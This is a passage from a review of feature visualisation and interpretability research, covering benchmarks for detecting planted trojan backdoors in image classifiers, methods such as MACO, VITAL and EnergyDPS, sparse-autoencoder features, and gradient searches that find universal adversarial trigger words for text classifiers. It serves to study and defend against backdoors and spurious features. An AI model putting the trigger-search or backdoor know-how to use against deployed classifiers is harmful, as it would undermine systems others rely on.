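Images for hidden units were less helpful than images for the class unit. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through several units together, and that most of the units they visualised had little to do with it. The way they chose the units may have made this worse. They doubled each unit's activation on ordinary photographs and kept the ten that raised the target class most. A unit that responds only to a smiley emoji would be inactive on nearly all of those photographs, so doubling its activation would rarely have any effect. The software also failed on some units and returned blank grey images.

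Some of the scores are misleading. TABOR's images looked like random noise, yet 47 per cent of viewers correctly chose the strawberry patch and 45 per cent the jellybean style. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to resemble those options more than the others. Chance resemblance can also lower a score. Only 1 per cent of people shown the CPPN images for the class unit chose the strawberry, far fewer than would have by guessing. A single score below about 50 per cent is therefore weak evidence that anyone recognised the trigger.

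By that standard, no style trojan was reliably identified. The highest score for one was 45 per cent, with TABOR's noise, and people who saw the images from all nine methods did worse than chance. The two generator methods and SNAFUE worked best on natural objects, and with each of them between 96 and 100 per cent of people identified the sandwich. But the two generator methods differed greatly on the fork, which 98 per cent of people identified when the generator's activations were adjusted and 1 per cent when the generator was retrained. With only 12 triggers and differences this large, a different set of triggers could easily change the ranking of the best methods.

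The comparison between kinds of trojan is also imperfect, because the options were words for natural features and pictures for patches and styles. Still, a strong association is evidently not enough to make a trigger visible. People missed the style trojans, which fooled the network at least 82 per cent of the time, but often found the natural-feature trojans, which worked less than half the time.

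An automatic test worked less well here than in the forced-choice experiments. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, gave the correct option an average confidence of 6 to 21 per cent, depending on the method. Rating how similar two photographs look is probably easier for a program than recognising a distorted image of a fork.

Photographs did as well as or better than optimised images in most of the earlier experiments, but the top photographs from a dataset can't show a trigger that the dataset doesn't contain. This is the main reason Casper and colleagues give for using methods that create new inputs. They also tested 16 methods that mark the important pixels in an existing image. Even when the image contained the trigger, most of them located it little or no better than a program that marks edges.

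### What the competition entries did better

The same laboratory then invited other researchers to beat the 49 per cent record. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four featured entries, and MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* gives their ranking.

Jieun Yun and colleagues won and set a new record. They retrained an image generator, as in the earlier benchmark, with a penalty on patches that resemble the target class. They also compared the network's mistakes with those of a clean network and kept the most effective patches from several training runs. Moore and colleagues came second. Their method also discouraged resemblance to the target class, then used CLIP to describe the resulting pattern in words and a diffusion model to make a clearer picture from the pattern and description.

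Angus Nicolson came third with TextCAVs, a method that makes no images. It estimates how much a concept such as "carrot" raises the score for a class, and lists the concepts that have more effect in the flawed network than in a clean one. Tagade and Rumbelow's prototypes came fourth. Their method no longer maximised the logit, but the ordinary features of a class still hid the trojan in some images.

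The best entries therefore dealt with the cicada problem by penalising the target class's usual appearance or by subtracting what a clean network does. People still struggled with the style trojans.

The organisers had published the 12 triggers, so entrants could adjust their methods until the right object appeared. Four other trojans with secret triggers were a fairer test.

| Secret trigger | Target class | How often it worked | Entries that named it |
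|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24% | 5 of 5 |
| Carrot | Drum | 32% | 3 of 5 |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 18% | 4 of 5 |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40% | 3 of 5 |

Yun's team and Nicolson found all four. Moore's team and Tagade and Rumbelow found three each. A fifth entrant, who used SNAFUE, found only the spoon and guessed "boxing gloves" for the punching bag, which is a normal association rather than the planted one. Here too, the strongest trojan wasn't the easiest to find. The researchers could use any evidence they liked, so these results show what a specialist can do with the tools, not what an untrained viewer can learn from the images.

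### Subtler flaws

Everyone in these tests knew that a flaw existed and which class it affected, but an auditor would first have to find out whether there was a flaw at all. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) tested this first step with 24 unusual versions of ResNet-50 and 12 normal ones that differed from each other only in their random starting weights.

One of their methods was the caricature, an image optimised to exaggerate what a layer detects in a given photograph. If f(x) is the layer's list of activations for photograph x, the program looks for the image x′ that maximises f(x′) · f(x), with the usual regularisers. A second program then measures how different the caricatures from two networks look. The anomaly score is

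A = (average distance from the suspect network's caricature to the normal ones) / (average distance between the normal ones).

If normal networks' caricatures typically differ from each other by 0.40 and the suspect network's differs from them by 0.50, the score A is 1.25. Denain and Steinhardt averaged this score over 50 photographs and seven layers, and counted a network as detected if its average was higher than that of every normal network.

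Caricatures detected all six networks with backdoors, but only one of four networks that had learned to rely on a class number printed in the corner of some training images. They missed a network trained on photographs with blurred faces and all three networks trained without examples of one class.

This method can detect a backdoor without showing what the backdoor looks like. The 50 photographs were ordinary test images without the trigger, so the difference between the caricatures may have been a side effect of the training. Denain and Steinhardt also checked whether the score is higher for photographs that a flaw affects. In the deepest layer they tested, a photograph with the backdoor's trigger scored higher than one without it 69 to 93 per cent of the time. In the earliest layers, the figure was close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. For the printed numbers, it was between 51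 and 64 per cent even in the deepest layer.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) made the strength of the flaw adjustable. Its benchmark has 130 models that each recognise an object but give it a lower score unless some other condition holds. One model, for instance, gives birds a lower score unless they are on a beach. An AI agent creates and edits images, observes the model's scores and proposes a description of what the model relies on. It then tests the description on new images and revises it if the predictions fail.

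The agent's descriptions predicted the models' scores better than descriptions based only on the highest-scoring images. They were less accurate when the planted preference was weaker, and for unusual preferences such as an apron detector's preference for men. The researchers suggest that the agent's expectations limit the explanations it considers. A person's expectations could have the same effect when they look at an optimised image.

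In ten further models, the score depended on two conditions. When both had to hold, as with a wooden bench on a beach, the agent found both in four out of five models. When either was enough, it found both in only one out of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first. Similarly, if a unit responds to several things, a single optimised image may show only one of them.

The agent did not use optimised inputs, so these results don't measure how well feature visualisation works. The benchmark would also be a poor test of images optimised for hidden units, because Li and colleagues built each model by joining two existing detectors with a rule, and no unit learned the planted preference during training.

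### From planted flaws to ordinary features

Casper and colleagues warn that trojans may be much easier to find than natural flaws, because training tends to make the planted association strong. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, give some theoretical support for using trojans as a substitute for natural features. They show that nobody can distinguish the two in a training set without assumptions about the data. But their detection method assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. If that is usually true, trojans are an easier test than natural flaws.

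*EX-RAY* (2021) reports that networks without trojans also have natural backdoors, which are ordinary features that can switch the network's answer from one class to another. Planted backdoors were easier to remove, and a program could tell them from natural ones by comparing the features that separate the two classes.

There are two other reasons why success with trojans may overstate what the images can do. The triggers are all things that people can recognise, so *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* predicted that strongly regularised methods would do well. A generator that tends to draw familiar objects has an advantage when the feature to be found is a fork, but might be at a disadvantage when it is an outline shared by cats and cars. Two of the best competition entries also relied on comparison with a clean network. Such a network may not exist for a natural flaw, since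 another classifier trained on the same photographs is likely to learn the same flaw.

A method's failure on this test, on the other hand, may understate how useful its images are for ordinary units. A planted trigger is only one of the things that the network has learned about the target class, and the search may show the others instead. When a researcher visualises a hidden unit to find its main function, the search is most likely to show that function. The Fourier method's failure to reveal a fork behind "cicada" is therefore compatible with its success on the curve detectors. The failure is stronger evidence against relying on the method to find a rare second function, which is closer to what a safety auditor would need.

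Researchers can also look for natural flaws directly and test each one by experiment, as in the noodle test. Casper's earlier *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries Are Interpretability Tools* used optimised patches to guess at false associations, then pasted natural images into photographs to check whether the network's classification changed.

SNAFUE automates the process. On an ordinary ResNet-18, it produced working examples of all nine attacks of this kind that Casper and colleagues knew of, including three from the activation-atlas research. It also found that adding a cat can make the network mistake an envelope for a carton, and that adding a young child can make it mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle.

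Most of these successes involved classes that the network already tended to confuse. For such pairs, 6.9 per cent of the images SNAFUE selected changed the answer to the intended class at least half the time. For unrelated pairs, where the original class was an item of clothing and the target was a traffic-related object, only one image in 1,000 did so. Most of the planted trojans are strong associations between unrelated things. Such associations seem to be either rare in an ordinary network or hard for this method to find.

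When the flaw isn't known in advance, images that successfully fool a network can still be hard to interpret. One set of images made the network mistake a redbone for a vizsla, another breed of dog. Several of the images contained brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass, and the researchers could not tell by looking which of these contributed to the error.

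## Newer image models and ways to keep optimised images natural

The restrictions a program places on the search strongly affect what a viewer sees in an optimised image, as the trojan tests showed. Restrictions that had worked on InceptionV1 began to fail as image models became deeper. Some researchers responded by training networks that need no restrictions, while others based the restrictions on real photographs.

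### Classifiers that resist small changes

Ordinary training looks for weights that minimise the average loss L(x, y), a measure of how wrong the classifier is about image x with label y. Robust training, also called adversarial training, minimises the average of

max L(x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

For each training image, the program searches for the change, no larger than ε, that most increases the classifier's error. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image.

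Robust training affects optimised images by changing which patterns a classifier relies on. Suppose two numbers describe an image. The strength of a large pattern, a, is 1 for cats and −1 for cars, and the strength of a faint, fine pattern, b, is 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for cars. Scoring images by 20b separates the classes as well as scoring them by a, so ordinary training can produce a classifier that relies on b. But an attacker who can change either number by up to 0.1 can move a cat's b from 0.05 to −0.05, which changes the score 20b from 1 to −1, and can only reduce the score a from 1 to 0.9. Robust training therefore favours a. Gradient ascent on a strengthens the large pattern, whereas ascent on 20b alters only the faint one, which people may not notice.

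In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used plain gradient ascent, with no penalties, random shifts or image prior, on robust ResNet-50 classifiers. They maximised individual units in the last layer before the class scores. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the result often looked like the starting image or showed patterns that were hard to make out. With a robust one, recognisable features such as stripes appeared, and a given unit produced the same feature whether the search began from noise or various photographs. The feature also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

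They also tried to alter one photograph so that it produced the same last-layer activations as another. In the ordinary network, they could nearly match the activations without visibly changing the first photograph. In the robust network, they could come close only by changing it far more than the ε used in training, and the result then resembled the second photograph.

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) used one robust classifier per dataset to generate images, fill in missing parts, sharpen blurry pictures and turn one kind of object into another. They did all of this only by following the gradient to raise class scores. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses a robust classifier to steer an image generator, because raising an ordinary classifier's class score tends to change the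 image in imperceptible, meaningless ways.

Engstrom and colleagues point out that plain ascent avoids mixing the effects of a penalty or prior with those of the model. The clearer images also fit the finding that people predicted responses better with optimised images from a robust ResNet-50. But the prior is now part of the training, because researchers choose changes that people ignore and so push the network towards features that people use. The images also reflect only the robust network, and an ordinary classifier trained on the same photographs may rely on different features. Robust training doesn't help someone who has to examine an existing model.

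Training a classifier to be robust to changes in its input slightly lowers its accuracy. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against smaller changes, which keeps its accuracy high and still works for making images.

### CLIP's multimodal neurons

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image network and a text network. Training adjusts both networks so that an image from the internet and its accompanying text produce similar outputs. The image network therefore learns from whatever people write about pictures rather than from a fixed list of classes.

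Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found neurons in the image network that respond to the same subject in different forms. One responds both to pictures of Spider-Man and to an image of the word "spider". OpenAI's summary, *Multimodal neurons*, lists others for geographical regions, facial expressions, religious imagery and famous people. The researchers used optimised images as one of their main tools, and also used images that activate the neurons, including images of words.

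This agreement is more convincing than the agreement between optimised images and photographs for neuron 4e:55. A cat's face and the front of a car can share an outline, but a costumed superhero and a printed word have almost no shape, texture or colour in common. The neuron's response to the word also can't be an artefact of the search, because nobody optimised that image. However, the response doesn't show why the network links the character to the name. The two often appear together on comic covers and film posters, so the neuron may have learned that association rather than anything closer to a concept.

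Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in every size of CLIP, but focused on a medium-sized version. They struggled to get feature visualisation to work on the largest models and could not say why.

### Why vision transformers were harder

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and combines information from all the patches in every layer. Fel and colleagues applied the 2017 Fourier method to one of these models to make ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They measured the average strength of the waves that make up those images, from coarse to fine. The fine waves were much stronger than in photographs, which made the images hard to read. The researchers had not seen this in older convolutional networks such as VGG.

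Fel and colleagues suspect that the 2017 method's boost to the coarse waves is too weak for very deep networks, where the fine waves eventually take over. Adding more random shifts and rotations did not solve the problem. They suspect depth rather than the transformer design itself, and the method also struggled with ResNet50V2, a convolutional network. But VGG and a modern transformer differ in many ways besides depth, so comparing them can't show that depth is the cause.

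Better images may not remove all of the difficulty, since participants in the same researchers' occlusion experiment found the vision transformer significantly harder to predict than VGG16 or ResNet-50.

### Fixing the strength of each wave

MACO, a method from Fel and colleagues, fixes the strength, or magnitude, of the waves that make up the image at their average values for photographs. The search can change only the phases, which determine where each wave's peaks fall.

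If three waves with strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 all peak at the same pixel, that pixel is 1.75 brighter than average. Moving the second wave by half a cycle reduces this to 0.75 without weakening any wave. The search can draw edges and outlines by lining up peaks and troughs, but it can't put more energy into fine detail than an average photograph contains. This constraint is a much weaker prior than a learned generator, because wave strengths alone don't specify any object.

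Fel and colleagues still apply noise and random crops at each step. They also average the gradients from the whole search to make a transparency mask that hides the parts of the image the search hardly affected.

The test of MACO used 500 class images for each of three models, two of them vision transformers. Six other classifiers assigned the intended class to between 48 and 97 per cent of the MACO images, depending on the pair of models, compared with 20 to 64 per cent for the 2017 method. MACO did better in all 18 comparisons, so its images contain more of the features that classifiers share. This makes them useful for studying how classifiers generally represent "white shark", but less useful for finding a peculiarity of one model.

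Removing parts of the method showed a trade-off between naturalness and activation. On one transformer, the full method reached an average logit of 5.1. Without the mask, crops and noise, the logit rose to 11.7, but the images' internal activations moved further from those of real photographs of the class. Fel and colleagues also warn that showing a false association may require an image whose waves differ from those of natural photographs. This could happen with a classifier that had learned to rely on a fine printed pattern.

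### Matching the activations of photographs

VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, optimises an image so that its activations are distributed like those of reference photographs, typically 50 per class. Suppose a channel returns 5, 9 and 7 at three positions in the image, while its average sorted values in the photographs are 0, 1 and 8. VITAL matches the values in order of size, so the targets for the three positions are 0, 8 and 1. It then changes the image to reduce the squared differences between the activations and their targets. An image that repeats an eye everywhere scores badly because it has too many high values, but the eye can appear in any position.

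For hidden units, the program estimates the weight of each activation by tracing the unit's response backwards through the network.

Görgün and colleagues measured how often the network under study and CLIP each recognised the class in an image. CLIP's scores for photographs serve as a baseline.

| Images | ResNet-50 | CLIP, on the ResNet-50 images | ViT-L-32 transformer | CLIP, on the ViT-L-32 images |
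|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 21% | 7% | 17% | 10% |
| MACO | 29% | 13% | 25% | 18% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% | 90% | 56% |
| Photographs | | 69% | | 66% |

VITAL's lead is large, but its images are made using statistics from photographs of the right class, which itself helps them score highly. The figures for MACO are also hard to reconcile with those of Fel and colleagues, who found that other classifiers recognised at least 82 per cent of the MACO images made for a ResNet. In Görgün and colleagues' test, the ResNet-50 recognised only 29 per cent of the MACO images made for it. The two groups used different versions of the network and different image sizes, and MACO appears to be sensitive to such choices. Görgün and colleagues found larger MACO images easier to read, but the ResNet-50's accuracy on them fell to 2 per cent.

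On average across 90 hidden units, VITAL's images activated the units slightly more than the 50 photographs that activated them most. Images from MACO and the 2017 method activated the units less than those photographs did, even though both methods are designed to maximise activation, so their images are poor evidence of what the units respond to most.

VITAL has difficulty with complicated scenes such as an ambulance, and it sometimes arranges an animal's parts unrealistically. Matching the distribution of activations specifies how much of each feature the image contains, but not where each part belongs.

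### The trade-off between naturalness and activation

All these methods balance high activation against keeping the image natural. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) formalise this balance. Let p(x) be the probability of image x among natural images, s(x) the activation it produces and q(x) the probability that a method shows it. They look for the q closest to p for which the average activation reaches a chosen level m.

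They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)), which is zero when q and p are identical. To find the minimum, we add one multiplier, β, for the required activation and another, μ, for the rule that probabilities add up to one:

Σ q log(q/p) − β(Σ q s − m) − μ(Σ q − 1).

Setting the derivative with respect to each q(x) to zero gives log(q(x)/p(x)) + 1 − βs(x) − μ = 0, and therefore

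q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x)).

At β = 0, the method draws natural images. As β rises, it increasingly favours images with high activation, even if they are rare. Suppose there are only three images: an ordinary photograph, an unusual photograph that activates the unit more, and a patch of static that activates it most.

| | Ordinary photograph | Unusual photograph | Static | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
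| p | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | |
| Score s | 1 | 5 | 12 | |
| Share at β = 0 | 99% | 1% | 0.0001% | 1.0 |
| Share at β = 1 | 62% | 34% | 4% | 2.8 |
| Share at β = 1.2 | 36% | 44% | 20% | 4.9 |
| Share at β = 2 | 0.03% | 0.8% | 99% | 11.9 |

The unusual photograph is probably the most informative of the three, but it has the largest share only when β is between about 1.15 and 1.32. Above that range, static has the largest share. A low prior probability for static doesn't always prevent this. At β = 2, a gap of 7 in the score multiplies the probability of static relative to the unusual photograph by e^14, or about 1.2 million, which outweighs the prior making static 10,000 times rarer.

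Searching for the best input finds the peak of log p(x) + βs(x), which is ordinary activation maximisation with a penalty. Zhou and colleagues object that this peak can look unlike images drawn from q. For example, if 10,000 pixels each independently followed the same bell curve around grey, the most probable image would be plain grey, but practically every random draw would be speckled. They therefore recommend drawing several images from q instead of finding its peak.

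They also argue against selecting all photographs above some activation threshold. Many of the selected images may lie just above the threshold, so a small change in the threshold can change much of the selection. In an artificial two-dimensional example, the formula gave a distribution closer to p than a threshold did at the same average score. The derivation guarantees this result because it defines the best method as the one that stays closest to p. The result doesn't show that people learn more from the resulting images.

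### Image generators as priors

Nobody can write down p(x) for photographs, so Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, an image generator that starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time until it has a picture. At each step, their method, EnergyDPS, also estimates the finished picture, calculates how to change the current noisy version so that the estimate activates the chosen feature more, and changes it in that direction. β sets the strength of this change. Sampling exactly from q would require a different correction at every noise level, which they can't calculate, so EnergyDPS samples from q only approximately.

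Two earlier methods, DiffExplainer and DEXTER, generate pictures from text prompts. As Zhou and colleagues describe them, DiffExplainer adjusts the numbers that represent a prompt until the pictures activate the target, while DEXTER searches for a prompt made of actual words. Both can therefore show only what a prompt can produce. This may work for an output class with a name, but words may not adequately describe a hidden feature that responds to a certain curve or mesh.

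Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on DINOv3, a large image model trained without labels, using features from a transcoder, a variant of a sparse autoencoder. On one feature that seemed to respond to wing-like patterns, DEXTER's best picture reached an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. However, this comparison applied both prompt methods to hidden features, and Zhou and colleagues expect prompts to work better on a different task.

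For 100 random features, four people and two AI models looked at sets of four pictures without knowing which method had made them. They described what the pictures had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. The four people's ratings averaged about 2.9 for EnergyDPS, 2.0 for MACO and 1.8 for DiffExplainer, and each person rated EnergyDPS highest. They disagreed sharply about MACO, which one rated 1.0 on average and another 2.8. Despite the higher clarity ratings for EnergyDPS, the raters' descriptions agreed only slightly more for it than for DiffExplainer.

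The comparison with MACO may not be fair. Zhou and colleagues' appendix expands the name as "masked augmentation-consistency optimization" and describes a search over pixels, whereas Fel and colleagues' method fixes magnitudes and searches over phases. The raters also did not judge sets of top natural examples for comparison.

EnergyDPS lets researchers study moderate activations, unlike most earlier methods. For one feature, pictures with a low activation showed green surfaces with lines like those of a tennis court, often without a ball. At higher activations, a tennis ball appeared in every picture and the background varied more. Someone who saw only the images with the highest activations would think the feature detects balls. This is a single example, but it suggests a way to address the finding that people learn little from extreme images about how a unit responds to less extreme ones.

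### Detail that the model never used

A strong prior can add convincing detail that has no effect on the unit. The formula shows how. Divide an image into a part u that affects the score and a part v that doesn't. Then

q(u, v) ∝ p(u) p(v | u) exp(βs(u)),

so q(v | u) = p(v | u). Once the program has chosen u, it draws v just as the prior would. If a unit responds only to beaks, and 70 per cent of natural pictures with beaks also show grass, then 70 per cent of the generated pictures will show grass. A viewer who looks for what four such pictures have in common may well answer "grass".

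This makes the clarity ratings harder to interpret. When raters are asked what several pictures share, a method scores better if its pictures have consistent detail, whether that detail comes from the feature or the prior. Measures of picture quality, on which EnergyDPS also did well, have the same weakness.

Each group of researchers has tested to some extent how its prior affects the pictures. Zhou and colleagues replaced their generator with one trained only on faces, and one of their two measures of picture quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while the other barely changed. They conclude that people should interpret the pictures in relation to the generator. Testing whether viewers described the features differently after the change would be more informative.

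Görgün and colleagues added photographs of other things to VITAL's references. With 20 added, CLIP recognised the intended class in 47 per cent of the images instead of 67 per cent, but the ResNet-50 still recognised it in 99.9 per cent. The added photographs had changed the images in ways that hardly affected the ResNet-50's classifications, so the network's own accuracy does not rule out misleading detail.

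They also made images of "agaric", a class of mushroom, with and without weighting activations by their contribution to the class score. The unweighted image showed a whole mushroom. The weighted one showed mainly the cap and the colour of its spores, which suggests that the stem came from the photographs and contributed little to the classification. They describe this as a choice between an image that is easy for people to understand and one that is faithful to the model. The weights are estimates, which researchers could check by covering the stem in the finished image and measuring how far the "agaric" score falls.

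MACO is less prone to this problem because it doesn't use a model that has learned what mushrooms look like. Its mask shows where the optimisation changed the image most, but a detail in the visible area could still be unnecessary.

### Optimised images for sparse-autoencoder features

The same methods can visualise a feature from a sparse autoencoder, since optimising the input can also increase that feature's activation. *SALVE* did this for a ResNet-18 trained to recognise ten classes. As the activation of a feature linked to "golf ball" increased, the image changed from noise to circular shapes and then to a dimpled texture.

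*SALVE* then changed the network's final weights to test whether such features affect its classifications. Suppressing a "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and left accuracy on the other classes almost unchanged. A "tower" feature was active for both churches and petrol pumps, but suppressing it reduced accuracy mainly on petrol pumps. Some old pumps are column-shaped, while churches have other distinctive parts such as stained glass. These edits show that the features affect classification, but they don't establish that the optimised image shows everything that activates them. This was also an easy case, because features near the output of a ten-class network tend to correspond to whole classes.

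Zhou and colleagues used EnergyDPS to compare 100 sparse autoencoder features with 100 individual neurons in DINOv3. GPT-5.4 rated the clarity of the resulting sets of pictures at 2.9 on average for features and 2.2 for neurons. This supports the use of sparse autoencoders against Cammarata's argument that most neurons already have one main function. But the ratings depend on how easy a feature is to recognise in four pictures. A neuron for V shapes might produce a cat, a car and a flame, and get a low rating even though it has a single function.

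Researchers can also use optimised images to check whether a direction represents a concept they chose in advance. *Probing the Probes* trained classifiers to find directions in a ResNet-50 for 148 concepts, such as "horse", and these classifiers detected their concepts with an average accuracy of 81 per cent. The researchers then trained other classifiers without any examples of the concept, using only images that the first ones had mistaken for it. These still detected the concept with 74 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Both sets of classifiers evidently relied on things that accompany the concept. Because high accuracy doesn't establish that a "horse" direction represents horses, the researchers used optimised images and other visualisations to look for unintended features.

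### Changing a feature in a photograph

Two features can be active in the same part of the same photographs, such as one for the presence of a pattern and another for its density. The top natural examples then look alike. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, separate such features by changing one of them and turning the result back into a picture. Their method, RecSAEI, works as follows:

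1. A vision transformer turns a photograph into a list of numbers h for each patch.
2. A sparse autoencoder finds the activation z of the chosen feature in each patch, and the direction w that the feature adds to h.
3. The program replaces h with h + (γ − 1)zw, where γ above 1 strengthens the feature and γ below 1 weakens it. It changes only the patches that account for most of the feature's activation.
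4. The altered patches pass through the transformer's last layer, and a separately trained decoder reconstructs an image.

Setting γ = 1 leaves h unchanged, so a viewer can compare the altered reconstructions with an unaltered one. The photographs that most activated one feature showed birds with pale tails, but the feature could also have been responding to the tail's position or to flight. Strengthening the feature turned the tail white without changing the bird's pose.

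Gu and colleagues tested whether this evidence helps to predict activations. They gave GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, different kinds of evidence about a feature and two similar photographs it had not seen. It had to choose the one with the higher activation. These are the results for features of DINOv3 on three of the four datasets:

| Evidence | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
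| Written description | 63% | 62% | 74% |
| Strongly activating photographs | 66% | 67% | 75% |
| Strong photographs and reconstructions | 68% | 68% | 71% |
| Strong and weak photographs | 73% | 73% | 77% |
| All three kinds of image | 75% | 74% | 76% |

Adding reconstructions to both kinds of photograph improved accuracy in seven of eight combinations of dataset and model, but usually by less than 2 percentage points. Adding weakly activating photographs helped considerably more, and they are much easier to obtain. The reconstructions helped most on birds and cars, where features depend on small differences within one kind of object.

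The method can also change features that describe the whole image, by working out which patch features contribute to them. When Gu and colleagues followed the full gradient of a whole-image feature instead, the reconstructed image soon collapsed and the feature stopped responding. They could make much larger edits when they restricted the change to the directions of a limited number of patch features. An unrestricted gradient can evidently lead away from natural images even when the program changes the network's internal activations rather than the image's pixels.

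The decoder could also add detail unrelated to the feature, but measuring whether the feature responds as intended can test for this. The response changed in the intended direction 87 per cent of the time for whole-image features, but only 64 per cent of the time for individual patch features. In roughly a third of the patch-feature cases, then, a viewer who interpreted the visible change as "more of the feature" would be mistaken, because the edit had not strengthened it.

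## Text classifiers and language models

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixel brightness can. Text models split their input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and look up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. The rest of the computation is ordinary arithmetic, so backpropagation can compute how the score changes with each number in an embedding. Gradient ascent can then adjust embeddings as it does pixels, but a small step produces an embedding that matches no token and so can't be read as text.

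Rounding embeddings to the nearest word doesn't solve this. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, optimised embeddings directly and found that their average cosine similarity to the nearest real word was only 0.24. The rounded phrases activated the target neurons less strongly than phrases from real text. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) hypothesises more generally that, for any chosen text, there are embeddings whose nearest words are that text but which make a model do a task almost as well as the best embeddings do. If so, the nearest words may have nothing to do with why the embeddings work.

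### Mixtures of words

Another approach starts with a blend of words and gradually narrows it to one word per position. At each position, the program stores a weight for every word in the vocabulary and gives the model the weighted average of their embeddings. Softmax turns the weights into proportions, so the gradient can shift weight smoothly from one word to another. But the best blend may be spread over many words, none of which has the same effect alone.

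Poerner and colleagues dealt with this using the Gumbel-softmax trick. If p_i is the weight of word i, the program adds random noise g_i to its logarithm, divides by a number τ called the temperature, and applies softmax again:

new weight of word i ∝ exp((log p_i + g_i)/τ).

Suppose three words have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Without the noise, a temperature (τ) of 0.1 raises each weight to the tenth power before rescaling, which gives the first word 99.4 per cent of the total. Adding the noise gives the second word the largest share in 30 per cent of draws. The program lowers τ slowly, so the input starts as blends of words and ends close to single words.

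The Gumbel method was tested on Imaginet, a small model trained on about 566,000 image captions. One half predicts the next word, and the other predicts visual features of the scene. The method's five-word phrases activated neurons more strongly than the best phrases in the captions. For a neuron that predicts "race", the best caption phrase was about horses, while the optimised phrase included both "horseback" and "motocycles" (the misspelling is in the model's vocabulary).

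The optimised phrases also separated content words from function words. The best caption phrase for one visual neuron was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", while the optimised phrase was a string of foods with no "a" or "and". Function words seldom appeared in the optimised phrases for visual neurons, but they did appear in those for next-word neurons, such as "stares to their" for the next word "left". Poerner and colleagues concluded that the visual half of the model largely ignores function words and that the language half has learned some syntax. A search through captions could not have shown this difference, because nearly all captions contain function words.

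### Ranking swaps with the gradient

Most later methods keep real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to decide which swaps to try. If a position holds a token with embedding e, the predicted gain from replacing it with a token whose embedding is e′ is

(e′ − e) · ∇f.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the gradient at one position is (2, −1) and the current word is at (0, 0). The predicted gain is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1 for a candidate word at (1, 1) and 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 for one at (1, −1), so the second looks like the better swap.

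The prediction assumes that the score keeps changing at the same rate between the old word and the new one. That is reasonable for a tiny step, but swapping a word is a large step. If the true score is f = 2a − b + 2ab, its gradient at (0, 0) is (2, −1), as before, but the true gain is 3 for the first candidate and 1 for the second, the reverse of the prediction. The program therefore uses the gradient to shortlist candidates from the whole vocabulary, which takes little compute, and then runs the model on each shortlisted text to get its real score.

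Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how rough the gradient predictions are by testing token swaps for 50 sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Swaps near the top of the shortlist increased the activation hardly more often than swaps further down, but they produced a disproportionately large share of the total gain. When candidates came from the model's own word predictions instead, many useful swaps had poor gradient rankings. The most underrated were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens.

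### What optimised phrases revealed about classifiers

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) uses ranked swaps to search for words that push a classifier towards a chosen class whatever text follows them. The method puts the same words in front of many inputs and averages the gradient over those inputs. The words it finds may therefore indicate how the classifier behaves in general, whereas a change that works on one sentence may depend on that sentence.

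Classifiers trained on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. Adding the word "nobody" to the start of the second sentence made one such classifier label 99.43 per cent of the entailment pairs as contradictions.

"Nobody" is an awkward example, since a person might also think it changes the meaning of the sentence. That explanation doesn't apply to other words. The table shows the same classifier's accuracy on entailment pairs with different words added.

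| Added word | How the researchers found it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 89.46% |
| nobody | Gradient search | 0.15% |
| sad | Gradient search | 0.50% |
| championship | Gradient search | 0.06% |
| no | Word counts in the dataset | 2.26% |
| tv | Word counts in the dataset | 1.45% |
| naked | Word counts in the dataset | 3.77% |

For the last three rows, Wallace and colleagues ranked words by how much more often they occur with the "contradiction" label than chance would predict. "Nobody" ranked first, and other words from the gradient search also ranked high for their target labels. Words chosen from the counts alone, without optimisation, fooled the classifier almost as well as those from the search. This is good evidence that the classifier had learned which words go with which label, and "tv" shows that the effect isn't limited to negation. The search words also reduced the accuracy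 of a third classifier that wasn't used in the search, which suggests that the cause is the shared training data rather than a peculiarity of one network.

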